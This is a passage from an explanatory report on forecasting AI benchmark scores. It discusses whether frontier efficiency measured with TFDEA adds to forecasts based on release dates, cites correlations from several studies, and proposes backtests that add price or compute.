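| Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for 2026 | Published in advance | No simple baseline | Three benchmarks |
| Survey for 2025 | Collected in advance | No simple baseline | Five benchmarks |

The last two are the most convincing because the forecasts were made before the results were known. They also cover about a year, which is closer to what most forecasters need than a two-month backtest. But it is the same year for both, and three of the survey's five benchmarks are the ones Pimpale and colleagues used. The same methods could have looked much worse in a year with slower progress.

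### Does frontier efficiency improve on the release date?

No study here isolates how much frontier efficiency adds to a forecast based on release dates alone. It may add little to a forecast of the record score. Every record-holder has an efficiency of 1 when it comes out, so efficiency can't distinguish one record-holder from another. If all models have equal inputs, TFDEA calculates its rate only from record scores and their dates, which a trend line also uses. The two methods then differ only in how they average past progress.

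Efficiency is more useful for forecasting the performance of models that don't set records. Pimpale and colleagues found that release date accounted for over 91% of the variation in ability among frontier models, whether they measured ability by PC-1 or Elo. Across models in general, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that release date accounts for only about half of the variation in the main factor behind benchmark scores (R² = 0.505).

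After the study adjusted every benchmark for release date, the main factor still accounted for 59.6% of the variation the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%. A model that is strong for its release date on one benchmark therefore tends to be strong on others. Frontier efficiency is one way to measure that strength.

Making forecasts with and without efficiency at many past cutoff dates would show whether efficiency reduces the error. For example, if a developer's past models had an average efficiency of 0.9 at release and the trend predicts a record of 80% next year, a forecast using efficiency would give 72% for the developer's next model. A forecast from the date alone would give every developer's model the same score.

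A similar test could add price or training compute to the release date. Pimpale and colleagues used compute in place of the date, so we can't tell from their comparison whether using both would have worked better. Gundlach and colleagues combined date and price in one equation, but they fitted it to past scores and did not test it on later ones. Someone could run that test now with archived data, at least for price.
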